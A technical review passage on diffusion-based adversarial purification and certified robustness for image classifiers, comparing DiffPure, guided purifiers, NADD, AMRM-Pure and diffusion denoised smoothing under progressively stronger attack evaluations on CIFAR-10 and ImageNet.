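Each reverse step needs one denoiser call, so DiffPure makes 100 calls per image at t* = 0.1 and 150 at t* = 0.15. On an NVIDIA V100 GPU, Nie and colleagues measured 10.6 seconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, compared with 0.055 seconds without DiffPure. An ImageNet image at t* = 0.15 took 17 seconds, 276 times as long as without DiffPure. On the newer H100, Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.1 seconds for DiffPure with 100 steps on ImageNet. A variant that purifies each image eight times in a row, using 620 steps in total, took 47 seconds.

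The computation required also limits how thoroughly anyone can test the defence. An attack with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step runs the purifier 4,000 times per image. If each run takes 100 denoiser calls, the attack needs 400,000 calls for a single test image, not counting gradient computation. Evaluators therefore usually measure robust accuracy on a few hundred images, and have often settled for approximate gradients or fewer attack steps.

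### Steering the output towards the input

Guided purifiers are meant to avoid the trade-off over noise by adding a lot of noise and then steering the reverse chain back towards the input. GDMP (2022) does this at each reverse step. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes a related method, MimicDiffusion, which tries to imitate the path the chain would have taken from the clean image and measures distance by summing absolute differences. The paper also criticises guided methods for lacking basic evaluations. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) uses the output of a fixed edge detector applied to the input as guidance.

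The defence has only the attacked image to guide it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that GDMP keeps the output so close to this image that it restores the perturbation, citing its poor results against attacks that use full gradients. Guidance from the classifier's own predictions has a similar weakness, since a classifier that is already wrong pushes the image further into the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws, Dou and colleagues list one such method, COUP, at 41.7% robust accuracy and DiffPure, with a larger classifier, at 42.2%. The comparison doesn't clearly show that this kind of guidance helps.

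Nguyen and colleagues' own design, Noise Amplified Diffusion Defence (NADD), keeps the pull but changes its target and stops it early. The target is the input plus a random vector whose length lies between 0.75 and 1. They intend the output to land in a ring around the input, far enough away to lose the attack and near enough to keep the subject. Each reverse step then becomes

x ← x + w · (target − x) + (1 − w) · (ordinary denoising step)

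where the weight w lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks slowly as the noise level falls. Below a chosen noise level w is zero, and the denoiser finishes alone. When the pull continued to the very end in one of their experiments, robust accuracy dropped to nearly zero, which is direct evidence that steering towards an attacked image restores the attack.

For CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues start with noise of standard deviation 16. If pixels run from −1 to 1, as is usual for this type of diffusion model, that corresponds to about step 740 on DDPM's schedule, where very little of the image remains. But their formula and settings make w roughly 0.9, so each corrected step covers about nine tenths of the remaining distance to the target. A few steps therefore bring the image very close to the target, however much noise it started with. The correction stops at a noise level of 0.585, or about step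 170, which is not far above DiffPure's usual setting. Most of the cleaning probably happens after the correction stops. However, robust accuracy improved as they raised the starting noise up to 16, so the early stage has some effect.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10, NADD kept 59.5% accuracy under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws, and 71.1% under AutoAttack. The eight-run variant of DiffPure kept 55.8% and 70.5%. With only 512 test images, the difference under AutoAttack is too small to be meaningful. The PGD test is fairly strong because NADD needs so few purification steps that the attack can use full gradients through the whole purifier. An adversarially trained classifier still did better on the PGD test, with 66.0%.

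On ImageNet at 4/255, NADD kept 44.2%, which Nguyen and colleagues present as a record for purification and adversarial training alike. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone. Dou and colleagues cite several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences, so the record is less secure than the CIFAR-10 result. Nguyen and colleagues report no fixed-randomness test and leave attacks tailored to their correction step for future work. The gain in speed is easier to establish: 29 steps and 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100. (Some of the solvers that suit NADD call the denoiser twice per step, so the number of calls may be nearly double the number of steps.)

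### Less randomness and fewer steps

A deterministic reverse chain follows a smooth path from the noised image to a clean one, so the only randomness is the noise added at the start. Nie and colleagues tested one with the same CIFAR-10 denoiser, classifier and noise level. Clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 90.8%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%.

They attribute the fall to the loss of randomness, which makes the defence easier to attack. The Gaussian example in the previous section suggests another explanation, that a deterministic chain removes less of a perturbation than a random one. The random chain's advantage should last if it comes from removing more of the attack, but a better attack will shrink it if the noise mainly makes the attacker's gradients less reliable. DiffPure's later decline to 46.8% suggests that unreliable gradients accounted for at least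 part of the advantage.

Deterministic paths are still attractive because a network can learn to jump straight to their ends. A *consistency model* maps every point on a path to the clean image at its end. When it is trained by distillation, an existing diffusion model takes one small step along the path, and the new network learns to give matching outputs for the points before and after the step. After training, a single call replaces the whole chain. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) gives the deterministic path and one-step generation as the two reasons to use such models for purification. Its method searches for a suitable latent vector, a compact code from which the model generates an image. The search calls the model repeatedly, so it benefits from each generation needing only one step.

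*Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* purifies in a single step. Because adversarial noise differs from the Gaussian noise a diffusion model removes, it adds a training objective aimed at adversarial noise. *DBLP* (2025) similarly trains its network to give the same clean output for a noised image whether or not the image also carries an attack. Both therefore lose part of DiffPure's original appeal, which was that its denoiser had never seen an attack. A later section covers purifiers trained this way. One-step purifiers are also easier to attack, since computing exact gradients through one call needs little memory. High robust accuracy is therefore harder to achieve but more believable.

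### Cleaning by optimisation

AMRM-Pure, by Dou and colleagues, replaces the noising and denoising with a search. It relies on a network that fills in missing parts of images. The program divides the input into patches, hides some of them and has the network reconstruct the hidden ones from the rest. Dou and colleagues found that a perturbation too faint to see makes these reconstructions much worse, because the network then relies on distant, unrelated patches. Their purifier therefore adjusts the input to make the reconstruction error smaller:

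x ← x − λ · sign(gradient of the reconstruction error)

Here λ is a small step size, and the program keeps the total change within a limit. This method uses PGD, an attack algorithm, for defence by lowering an error instead of raising one.

They tried two networks, a masked autoencoder and MaskDiT, of which only MaskDiT is a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws, robust accuracy was 40.5% with the frozen autoencoder and 50.6% with the frozen MaskDiT. Fine-tuning on attacked images raised the MaskDiT result to 62.1%. To separate the effect of the network from that of the procedure, they also used the same MaskDiT to add and remove noise as DiffPure does, and got 43.0%. The search therefore added almost 8 points with the same network. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, it raised robust accuracy from 13.6% to 24.4%. The gain over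 DiffPure on ImageNet at 4/255 was small, 32.3% against 30.2%, and clean accuracy was 2 points lower. On an A40 processor, AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT took 33 seconds for CIFAR-10 images, against 12 for DiffPure, but the two methods took about the same time on ImageNet.

The attack in this test may be weaker than it looks. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so an attacker can't use its exact derivative to predict how the purifier will respond to a change in the input. The strength of the test therefore depends on what smooth approximation, if any, the attacker uses. Dou and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at their own method, which searched for images that both fool the classifier and have a low reconstruction error. It did worse than their standard attack, and they concluded that the two goals conflict.

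The table compares these purifiers with an adversarially trained classifier. All figures are for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD with 200 steps and 20 noise draws. The AMRM-Pure row comes from Dou and colleagues and the others from Nguyen and colleagues. The attacks also did not all compute gradients in the same way, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
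|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% |
| AMRM-Pure, frozen MaskDiT | 92.0% | 50.6% |
| DiffPure variant with eight runs | 90.2% | 55.8% |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | 66.0% |

Some purifiers from 2026 have much higher reported accuracy under attack. *TARO* (2026) reports 88.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a larger classifier, but its attack takes only 20 steps and approximates the gradient through the purifier with a single step. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.1% under a 20-step BPDA attack, compared with 39.2% for the best earlier result. The choice of attack can make a large difference. With the same classifier and perturbation limit, Dou and colleagues' frozen MaskDiT purifier kept 83.4% accuracy under BPDA but 50.6% under the longer PGD attack.

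## How much of the robustness survives stronger tests

Nie and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used better attacks on the same defence and measured 46.84%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured 16.80% for a similar purifier with a smaller network. This further drop came from a different kind of test, in which the attacker knows the random noise that the defence will use.

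### Better gradients

The adjoint method that Nie and colleagues used retraces the reverse chain with a numerical solver, whose errors make the attacker's gradients slightly inaccurate. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shortened chain that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, which is also an approximation but fits in memory. Under PGD with gradients averaged over noise draws, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the shortened chain.

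The choice of attack mattered too. With the shortened chain, DiffPure still scored 63.60% under AutoAttack, well above the PGD result. Liu and colleagues (a different group from Liu and Wei) traced this to a flaw in AutoAttack's code, which accepts an altered image as soon as the classifier mislabels it once. A random defence may mislabel an image on one run and label it correctly on the next. They changed the code to run each candidate 20 times and keep the candidate with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's score then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, almost the same as under their own PGD attack. Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet record of 44.2% may be too high for the same reason, since it rests on AutoAttack alone.

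Liu and colleagues measured 48.93% robust accuracy for DiffPure, using exact gradients, 200 attack steps and 20 noise draws per step. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) fixed several errors in earlier gradient code and measured 48.05% with only ten attack steps. So three groups with different code agree that DiffPure correctly classifies a little under half of the test images under attack when it draws fresh noise and a single run decides the label.

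Guided purifiers lost more accuracy. GDMP fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% in Lee and Kim's test. Without guidance it kept 38.44%, which supports the argument that steering towards an attacked image restores the attack. MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attacker can affect the output only through the guidance. The original evaluation left out the gradient through that guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included it, accuracy fell from a claimed 92.67% to 25.78%, even with the label decided by a vote over 128 purifications of each image.

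They also prove a theorem about such attacks, which use accurate gradients through every call to the denoiser to steer the reverse chain itself towards an image of the wrong class. They write the denoiser's weights as if they changed with the input, although only its outputs do, but the practical point holds. The argument that an ideal reverse process returns plausible images near the input assumes exact scores. A trained network only estimates them, and an attacker can look for inputs where its estimates are poor.

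Better attacks also changed the comparison with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure improved classifiers that were already adversarially trained, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. In their tests, one such classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.03% on its own and 58.24% behind a purifier at t = 100. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 34.30%, against 60.90% for the best adversarially trained network in their comparison.

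On ImageNet at 4/255, the two approaches were about level, at 38.71% and 39.11%, but the attack ran for only 20 steps, and a longer one might have separated them. Liu and colleagues found that their own ImageNet purifier dropped from 46.92% to 35.31% when they increased the attack from 20 steps and 10 draws to 200 steps and 20 draws. The longer test took about a week on eight GPUs for 1,024 images.

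### When the attacker knows the noise

Even with exact gradients, an attacker has to prepare the image before the defence draws its noise. Each purification uses a set of random numbers, ξ, made up of the noise added at the start and the fresh noise at each reverse step. Once ξ is fixed, the purifier is a deterministic function. A fixed-randomness test gives the attack and the defence the same ξ.

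Liu and colleagues ran such tests on a DDPM denoiser used in the same way as DiffPure's. They revealed the noise in stages:

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward noise only | 45.41% |
| Reverse noise only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The right comparison for 16.80% is therefore 47.27%, not the 70.64% first published for DiffPure. The smaller network alone accounts for some of the difference, since DiffPure kept 55.96% under the same attack of 20 steps and 10 draws.

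The middle rows also show that knowing the initial noise helped the attacker very little as long as the reverse chain stayed random. This counts against the idea that the initial noise provides most of the robustness by washing out the perturbation. When Liu and colleagues used a deterministic reverse chain, the initial noise was the only randomness left, and revealing it removed nearly all the robustness.

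Liu and Wei independently ran a fixed-randomness test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a 40-step attack. Robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. The attack that gave the 71.9% figure did not average over noise draws. Averaging over 15 draws lowered robust accuracy to 59.3%, so roughly a quarter of the fall is due to the lack of averaging and the rest to knowledge of the noise.

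On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 63.7% to 29.5%. Exact gradients required too much compute, so Liu and Wei approximated them with BPDA on 200 images. Exact gradients would probably lower both figures.

Averaging gives the attacker limited help because it finds a perturbation that works moderately well against many versions of the purifier, while the defence uses only one. Liu and Wei compared the perturbations' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Perturbations made for two different noise draws had a similarity of 0.08. The similarity between an averaged perturbation and one made for the defence's actual draw was 0.17, so only about 17% of the averaged perturbation's length lay along the more effective direction.

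Liu and Wei explain the consequences with a simple geometric model. Near a given image, a perturbation fools the classifier if its component along one bad direction exceeds a threshold. The successful directions then form a cap on a sphere, and an attack aimed at the wrong noise draw tends to miss the cap. When they gradually turned perturbations from random directions towards the bad one on a classifier without a purifier, accuracy fell abruptly, as the model predicts. With the purifier, better-aligned attacks also did more damage, but every attack's similarity to the most effective direction was either below 0.2 or equal to 1. Liu and Wei covered the range in between with blends of that direction and random ones, and the damage grew smoothly with similarity. At equal similarity, real attacks did more damage than the blends, which suggests that they also exploit irregularities in the classifier's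 boundary that the geometric model leaves out.

### Where purified images end up

Purification moves attacked images farther from the originals, so the remaining robustness does not come from bringing them closer. Liu and Wei found that the average ℓ2 distance grew from 1.08 to 3.64 on CIFAR-10 and from about 3.5 to 17.7 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, structural similarity, which is closer to human perception and equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

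The attack has little to do with how far the purified image ends up from the original, since random noise of the same size gave almost the same final distance, 3.60. The purifier redraws fine detail in any image it receives, which moves the image much farther than the perturbation did. Purification noticeably shrank only much larger disturbances, such as random noise of length 16.1, which left the purified image 9.3 from the original.

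Purified images might instead resemble clean ones as a group, even if each is far from its own original, which is the kind of closeness the theorem about KL divergence concerns. Liu and Wei tested this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of a neural network's features for two sets of images. Purification brought the sets closer together, but a smaller distance did not mean greater robustness. For a purifier that skips the initial noise and runs only the reverse chain, raising t from 20 to 150 increased the distance from 0.150 to 0.201, yet accuracy in the fixed-randomness test rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

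Robustness tracked how much the purifier shrinks differences between similar inputs. Liu and Wei made many slightly altered copies of an image, at an average distance of 1.00 from their centre. After purification, the copies spread out to 3.28 when each got fresh noise, but ended up within 0.24 when all got the same noise. Measured as variance, the purifier's own randomness affected the output about 170 times as much as the differences between the inputs did.

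The neighbourhood can shrink even as its distance from the original grows, because a single draw of noise moves all the images in it away from the original and leaves them tightly clustered. The attacked image and its clean version become nearly identical, so the classifier usually gives them the same label. That label is correct if the resulting images still look like the right class.

The reverse chain causes nearly all of this shrinking. With ξ fixed, the forward process adds the same noise to both images, so it shrinks their difference only by scaling the images down, by at most about 10% at t = 100.

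### Predicting the robustness that remains

Liu and Wei define the *compression rate* for an image x_0, a perturbation η and a purifier f_ξ with fixed noise as

CR = ‖f_ξ(x_0 + η) − f_ξ(x_0)‖ / ‖η‖

At t = 100, an average of 23.1% of a small random perturbation remains after purification. An attack of 8/255 therefore affects the classifier roughly as much as an attack of 1.8/255 would without a purifier.

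This makes it possible to predict robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. Liu and Wei measured the distribution of the smallest perturbations that change the classifier's answer on purified images, then counted the share larger than the shrunken attack. The table compares their predictions with fixed-randomness tests on CIFAR-10 at t = 100.

| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
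|---|---|---|---|
| Forward noise, random reverse chain | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| No forward noise, random reverse chain | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Forward noise, deterministic reverse chain | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

These results help explain why DiffPure did better with a random reverse chain than with a deterministic one. The random chain keeps more than twice the accuracy of the deterministic one here, even though nothing is hidden from the attacker, so part of its advantage is real.

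The purifier without forward noise did best of the three, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than the standard random version's. So in this test, the noising step that gives DiffPure its theoretical justification hurt performance.

The noise level also has a large effect. For the standard random purifier, fixed-randomness accuracy was 0.1% at t = 10, 8.6% at t = 50 and 35.3% at t = 150. Stronger denoising therefore gives real protection, but it lowers clean accuracy, as described earlier.

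The compression rate can compare purifiers with little compute, but it can't replace an attack. It averages over random directions, while an attacker looks for directions that the purifier preserves. That may be why two of the three predictions are too high. The gap looks larger on ImageNet, where Liu and Wei predict 42.2% accuracy for the random chain, but their own approximate attack with fixed noise had already reduced accuracy to 29.5%. Clean accuracy differed between the two experiments, so their set-ups may not have matched exactly.

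*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) offers another check by testing purifiers with no randomness. These are image codecs, programs that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and some fill in plausible texture lost in compression. With one such codec in front of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy at 4/255 was 39.00% when the reconstruction was tuned for realism and 26.68% when it was not. With ordinary JPEG, it was 5.19%.

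These codecs show that a purifier can keep some accuracy under attack without using random noise to hinder the attacker, though they are not diffusion models. Räber and colleagues attribute the benefit to realism, the closeness of the output to the distribution of natural images. This seems at odds with the finding that distributional distance does not track the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Their attacks used ten steps by default, so longer attacks might narrow the gap in robustness between realistic and unrealistic codecs.

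### Whether a fixed-randomness test is fair

A real purifier draws its noise after the attacker has submitted the image. To compare the two situations, let c(δ, ξ) be 1 if the classifier is right for perturbation δ and noise ξ, and 0 if it is wrong. Against fresh noise, the best possible attack on an image leaves an accuracy of

min_δ E_ξ[ c(δ, ξ) ]

because the attacker must choose one δ for all possible draws. In a fixed-randomness test the attacker chooses δ after seeing ξ, which leaves

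E_ξ[ min_δ c(δ, ξ) ]

The second quantity can never exceed the first, so a fixed-randomness test understates the robustness of a defence that uses secret, fresh noise. The ordinary test can overstate it, because an imperfect attack may miss the best δ. For the DDPM purifier of Liu and colleagues, accuracy was 41.02% under a longer attack with fresh noise and 16.80% under the fixed-randomness test. The accuracy that the best attack would leave after a single attempt probably lies between these figures, though the fixed-randomness attack may also be imperfect.

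Liu and colleagues defend the test by arguing that the noise is an input to the model like any other, so an attacker who knows the weights but not the noise does not have full knowledge of the system. An attacker can also know the noise in practice, if they learn the seed of the random number generator. Liu and Wei go further and call the robustness measured with fixed randomness "bona fide". They treat the rest as gradient masking, in which a defence looks strong only because the attacker's gradients are poor.

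The robustness that fresh noise provides may be real rather than a result of gradient masking. Gradient masking normally means that an effective perturbation exists but the attack fails to find it. With fresh noise, there may be no single perturbation that works for most draws. Liu and colleagues looked for one by attacking 128 known noise draws at once. The classifier's loss rose only moderately, whereas an attack on a single known draw raised it steeply. They conclude that randomness can give real protection even when the attacker knows all the options. The experiment was small, with single-step attacks on 128 images, and it measured loss rather than accuracy.

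Liu and colleagues added a further random correction to DiffPure's reverse process, which raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.26% to 85.25%.

The fresh-noise figure is closer to the real risk for a system that keeps its noise secret and allows one attempt. The fixed-randomness figure better measures how much of an attack the denoiser removes, because it excludes the protection that comes from secret noise, which doesn't depend on what the model has learned about images.

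### Repeated attempts and majority votes

Because each purification uses fresh noise, a spammer facing a filter that purifies each message once can also resubmit the same image until the filter makes a mistake. Kassis and colleagues therefore used a worst-of-several test, which counts an image as broken if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong label. The test comes from an earlier paper on the DiffHammer attack, where the motivating example was a login system that locks a user out after about ten attempts.

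Suppose the system labels an attacked image correctly in 90% of runs. The image contributes 0.9 on average to the score in a single-run test, but it passes a worst-of-ten test, which requires all ten labels to be correct, with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. If the system instead takes the most common label among ten runs, at least six will be correct more than 99% of the time. For an image that the system labels correctly in only 40% of runs, the worst-of-ten score is almost zero, and the chance of at least six correct labels is 17%. Compared with a single run, voting therefore improves accuracy on images that the system usually gets right and reduces it on the others.

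On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 17.19% accuracy in the worst-of-ten test and 39.45% under majority voting, while GDMP kept 7.03% and 16.8%. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight purifications per image, DiffPure in front of a wide ResNet kept 12.11% in the worst case and 29.69% under majority voting. The DiffHammer evaluation had put DiffPure at 36.91% in the same kind of worst-case test on CIFAR-10, because gradient errors had again made it look more robust than it was.

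The worst-of-ten test runs ten random purifications at every step of the attack, which may last 100 steps, so an image can undergo as many as 1,000 purifications before it counts as robust. An image that the system mislabels once in a thousand runs would survive all 1,000 only 37% of the time. This standard is reasonable for a spam filter that allows unlimited attempts, but it is a poor guide to robustness against an attacker who gets only one, because an image that succeeded once during preparation may well fail when submitted.

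The table below lists the main CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. They differ in network, attack and definition of success, so they do not form a single downward trend.

| Source | System | Conditions | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | DiffPure | Fresh noise, one run, adjoint gradients | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | DiffPure | Fresh noise, one run, shortened-chain gradients | 46.8% |
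| Liu and colleagues | DiffPure | Fresh noise, one run, exact gradients | 48.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Smaller DDPM | Noise known to the attacker | 16.8% |
| Liu and Wei | DDPM | Noise known to the attacker | 23.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure, larger classifier | Fresh noise, any error in ten runs counts | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | DiffPure, larger classifier | Fresh noise, majority of ten runs | 39.5% |

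Majority voting recovers much of the robustness lost under the worst-of-ten test, but that does not make it better than a single purification judged by a single run. Lee and Kim had already combined 40 purification runs at t = 200, which raised clean accuracy by about 8 points but left robust accuracy level. The arithmetic above may explain this. The system is usually right on clean images, so voting removes occasional errors. Under a strong attack, it is wrong more often than not on many images, and voting makes those errors more consistent. Ten votes also take ten times the computation of a single purification, which is already slow.

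The final test by Kassis and colleagues replaces the 8/255 limit with a limit on how different the altered image looks, as estimated by a neural network trained to imitate human judgements of similarity. DiffPure's accuracy was then at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10, even when each label was decided by a vote over 128 purifications, and zero on ImageNet. An adversarially trained classifier did not help, with accuracy at 0.78%. These figures do not revise the earlier ones, because the attacker may make changes that the 8/255 limit forbids, but they show that robustness under a pixel limit does not extend to all changes that people would barely notice.

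The result here also depends on how much visual difference the attack is allowed. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested the *DiffBreak* approach with about half the permitted difference and found it less effective than a simpler attack with the same visual difference.

### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

If robustness depends partly on secrecy, it matters how well attacks work without access to the purifier in use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested this on ImageNet-style photographs by preparing attacks against one fast diffusion purifier and trying them, unchanged, on eight others: five based on diffusion, two smoothing filters and JPEG compression. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the attacks succeeded on an average of 80.4% of the images that all the systems had labelled correctly beforehand.

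This weakens the case for relying on hidden noise, because the attacker knew neither the noise nor the purifier that would process the image. It also limits the value of switching randomly between purifiers. But all the systems used the same undefended classifier, which the attacker knew, so the result does not show that attacks transfer when the classifier is also secret.

To see why the attacks carried over, the researchers mapped how each part of a purified image responds to small random changes in the input. They counted a location as restored if the output stayed within 2/255 of its value for the unaltered image. Purifiers seldom achieved this. More often they smoothed the change or redirected it, so that the output moved in the same direction whether the input had become brighter or darker. The locations that remained sensitive overlapped between purifiers, so an attack on one has a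 good chance of working on another.

The threshold may make diffusion purifiers appear to restore less than they do. The researchers averaged ten purifications per input to reduce the effect of random noise. Liu and Wei's ImageNet distances correspond to a typical change of about 10/255 per pixel value. If most of that change varies from run to run, an average of ten runs still fluctuates by about 3/255, which is more than the threshold. Some locations would then count as altered even if the perturbation had no lasting effect on them.

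## Guaranteed robustness from a single denoising step

The robust accuracies in the previous section are upper bounds, and a better attack could lower any of them again. Randomised smoothing provides a lower bound. It classifies many noisy copies of an input, returns the most common label, and uses that label's share of the copies to calculate a distance within which no perturbation can change the result. The standard formula for this distance comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019).

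### From a count of labels to a radius

Let f be any classifier and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + σε, where ε is a standard normal draw. Suppose f gives label A with probability at least p_A, and p_A is above one half. Then g returns A for every input x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

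The proof considers the worst possible f. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud, and a perturbation δ shifts it by ‖δ‖. The worst f gives label A to a share p_A of the original cloud but to the smallest possible share of the shifted one. Its boundary is flat, perpendicular to δ, and σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x, so the share with label A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R, and any other f with the same p_A gives label A at least as large a share. Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the label probabilities alone.

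For a neural network, p_A has no exact formula, so the program estimates it. It typically uses 100 noisy copies to pick the label, then counts how often the network assigns that label to 10,000 or 100,000 new copies. From this count, it computes a standard lower confidence bound on p_A. If the bound isn't above one half, the program abstains. With the usual settings, the chance that a certified radius is too large is at most 0.1% for each input.

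The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the cautious value of p_A is 0.9993, which gives R = 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies raises the limit only to 3.8σ, so larger radii need more noise, which makes the copies harder to classify.

### Putting a diffusion model in front

Classifiers trained only on clean photographs do badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on noisy images for each noise level σ. Their best ImageNet network had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, but its clean accuracy was only 67%.

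The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can also be a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this design with a custom-trained denoiser, but its certified accuracy was lower than that of classifiers trained on noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model and left both that model and the classifier unchanged. They call the method diffusion denoised smoothing.

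The only adjustment concerns the form of the noise. Smoothing produces x + σε, whereas the diffusion model expects √ᾱ_t·x + √(1 − ᾱ_t)·ε. Multiplying the noisy copy by √ᾱ_t gives the right form if

σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t

The program finds the noise level t that satisfies this equation, and then processes each copy in three steps:

1. It adds noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
2. It multiplies the result by √ᾱ_t and calls the denoiser once, which returns the estimate x̂_0 of the clean image.
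3. It classifies x̂_0 and adds the label to the count.

Papers usually give σ and R for pixels between 0 and 1, while the diffusion model uses a scale from −1 to 1, twice as wide. A σ of 0.25 therefore becomes 0.5, and the equation gives ᾱ_t = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. On DDPM's schedule this is about t = 145, somewhat more noise than DiffPure uses on CIFAR-10. If p_A is 0.9, the certified radius on the 0 to 1 scale is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The radius is 0.58 if p_A is 0.99 and 0.06 if p_A is 0.6.

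### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined an unconditional diffusion model with BEiT-large, a transformer that labels 88.6% of clean images correctly. They certified 1,000 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives the share of images with the correct label and a certified radius of at least the size shown.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
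|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear where the radius exceeds the limit of 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for the top row and 1.6 for the middle one. Papers usually report the best figure in each column, but anyone deploying a system has to choose the noise level before knowing the size of the attack. For example, a system that certifies 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 certifies none at 1.0.

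The best earlier method had reached 57% at a radius of 0.5, so the diffusion model improved on it by 14 points. At a radius of 3.0, the diffusion model did worse than specially trained classifiers, the best of which reached 23.4%. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 copies per image, certified accuracy was 76.7% at 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5, 45.3% at 0.75 and 32.1% at 1.0.

Some of this gain came from the classifiers, which had been trained on much larger image collections. When Carlini and colleagues used a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 0.75 was 40.0%, compared with 52.4% for the best earlier method without extra data. Fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 49.5%.

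Training the diffusion model on a wide range of noise levels also helped, even for removing noise at a single level. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the noise levels they learned from, and measured a classifier's accuracy on images noised at σ = 0.5 and then denoised. Accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

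### One step or many

Carlini and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in one step than on images from the full random chain, even though more steps usually give sharper pictures. A single step blurs the image, but the random chain adds fresh noise at every step, which destroys information about the input, and then generates detail that may belong to a different object.

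The disadvantage comes from the randomness, not the number of steps. A deterministic chain that called the denoiser 35 times raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on images noised at σ = 0.5 from 64.0% to 73.0%. A stronger classifier, a vision transformer, improved only from 71.6% to 73.1%, perhaps because blur affects it less. Certification needs thousands of noisy copies per image, so the small gain for a strong classifier may not justify 35 times as many denoiser calls.

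For each noisy copy, DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues, runs a random ten-step denoising chain 40 times, classifies the 40 results and counts only their most common label. Extra steps lowered certified accuracy without this inner vote but raised it when the vote was used.

The vote helps because the certified radius depends on how consistently f returns the same label. Suppose a single chain gives the correct label 60% of the time for every noisy copy of an image. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.13. A majority vote over 40 chains gives the correct label about 87% of the time, which raises the radius to 0.56. The theorem still applies because f can be any function, including a random one that includes a majority vote.

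On ImageNet, DensePure raised certified accuracy by an average of 7 points over diffusion denoised smoothing in the same tests. The gain on CIFAR-10 is less clear because Xiao and colleagues measured lower accuracy for diffusion denoised smoothing than Carlini and colleagues had. Compared with Carlini and colleagues' figures, DensePure has the same certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 and is about 5 points higher at 1.0.

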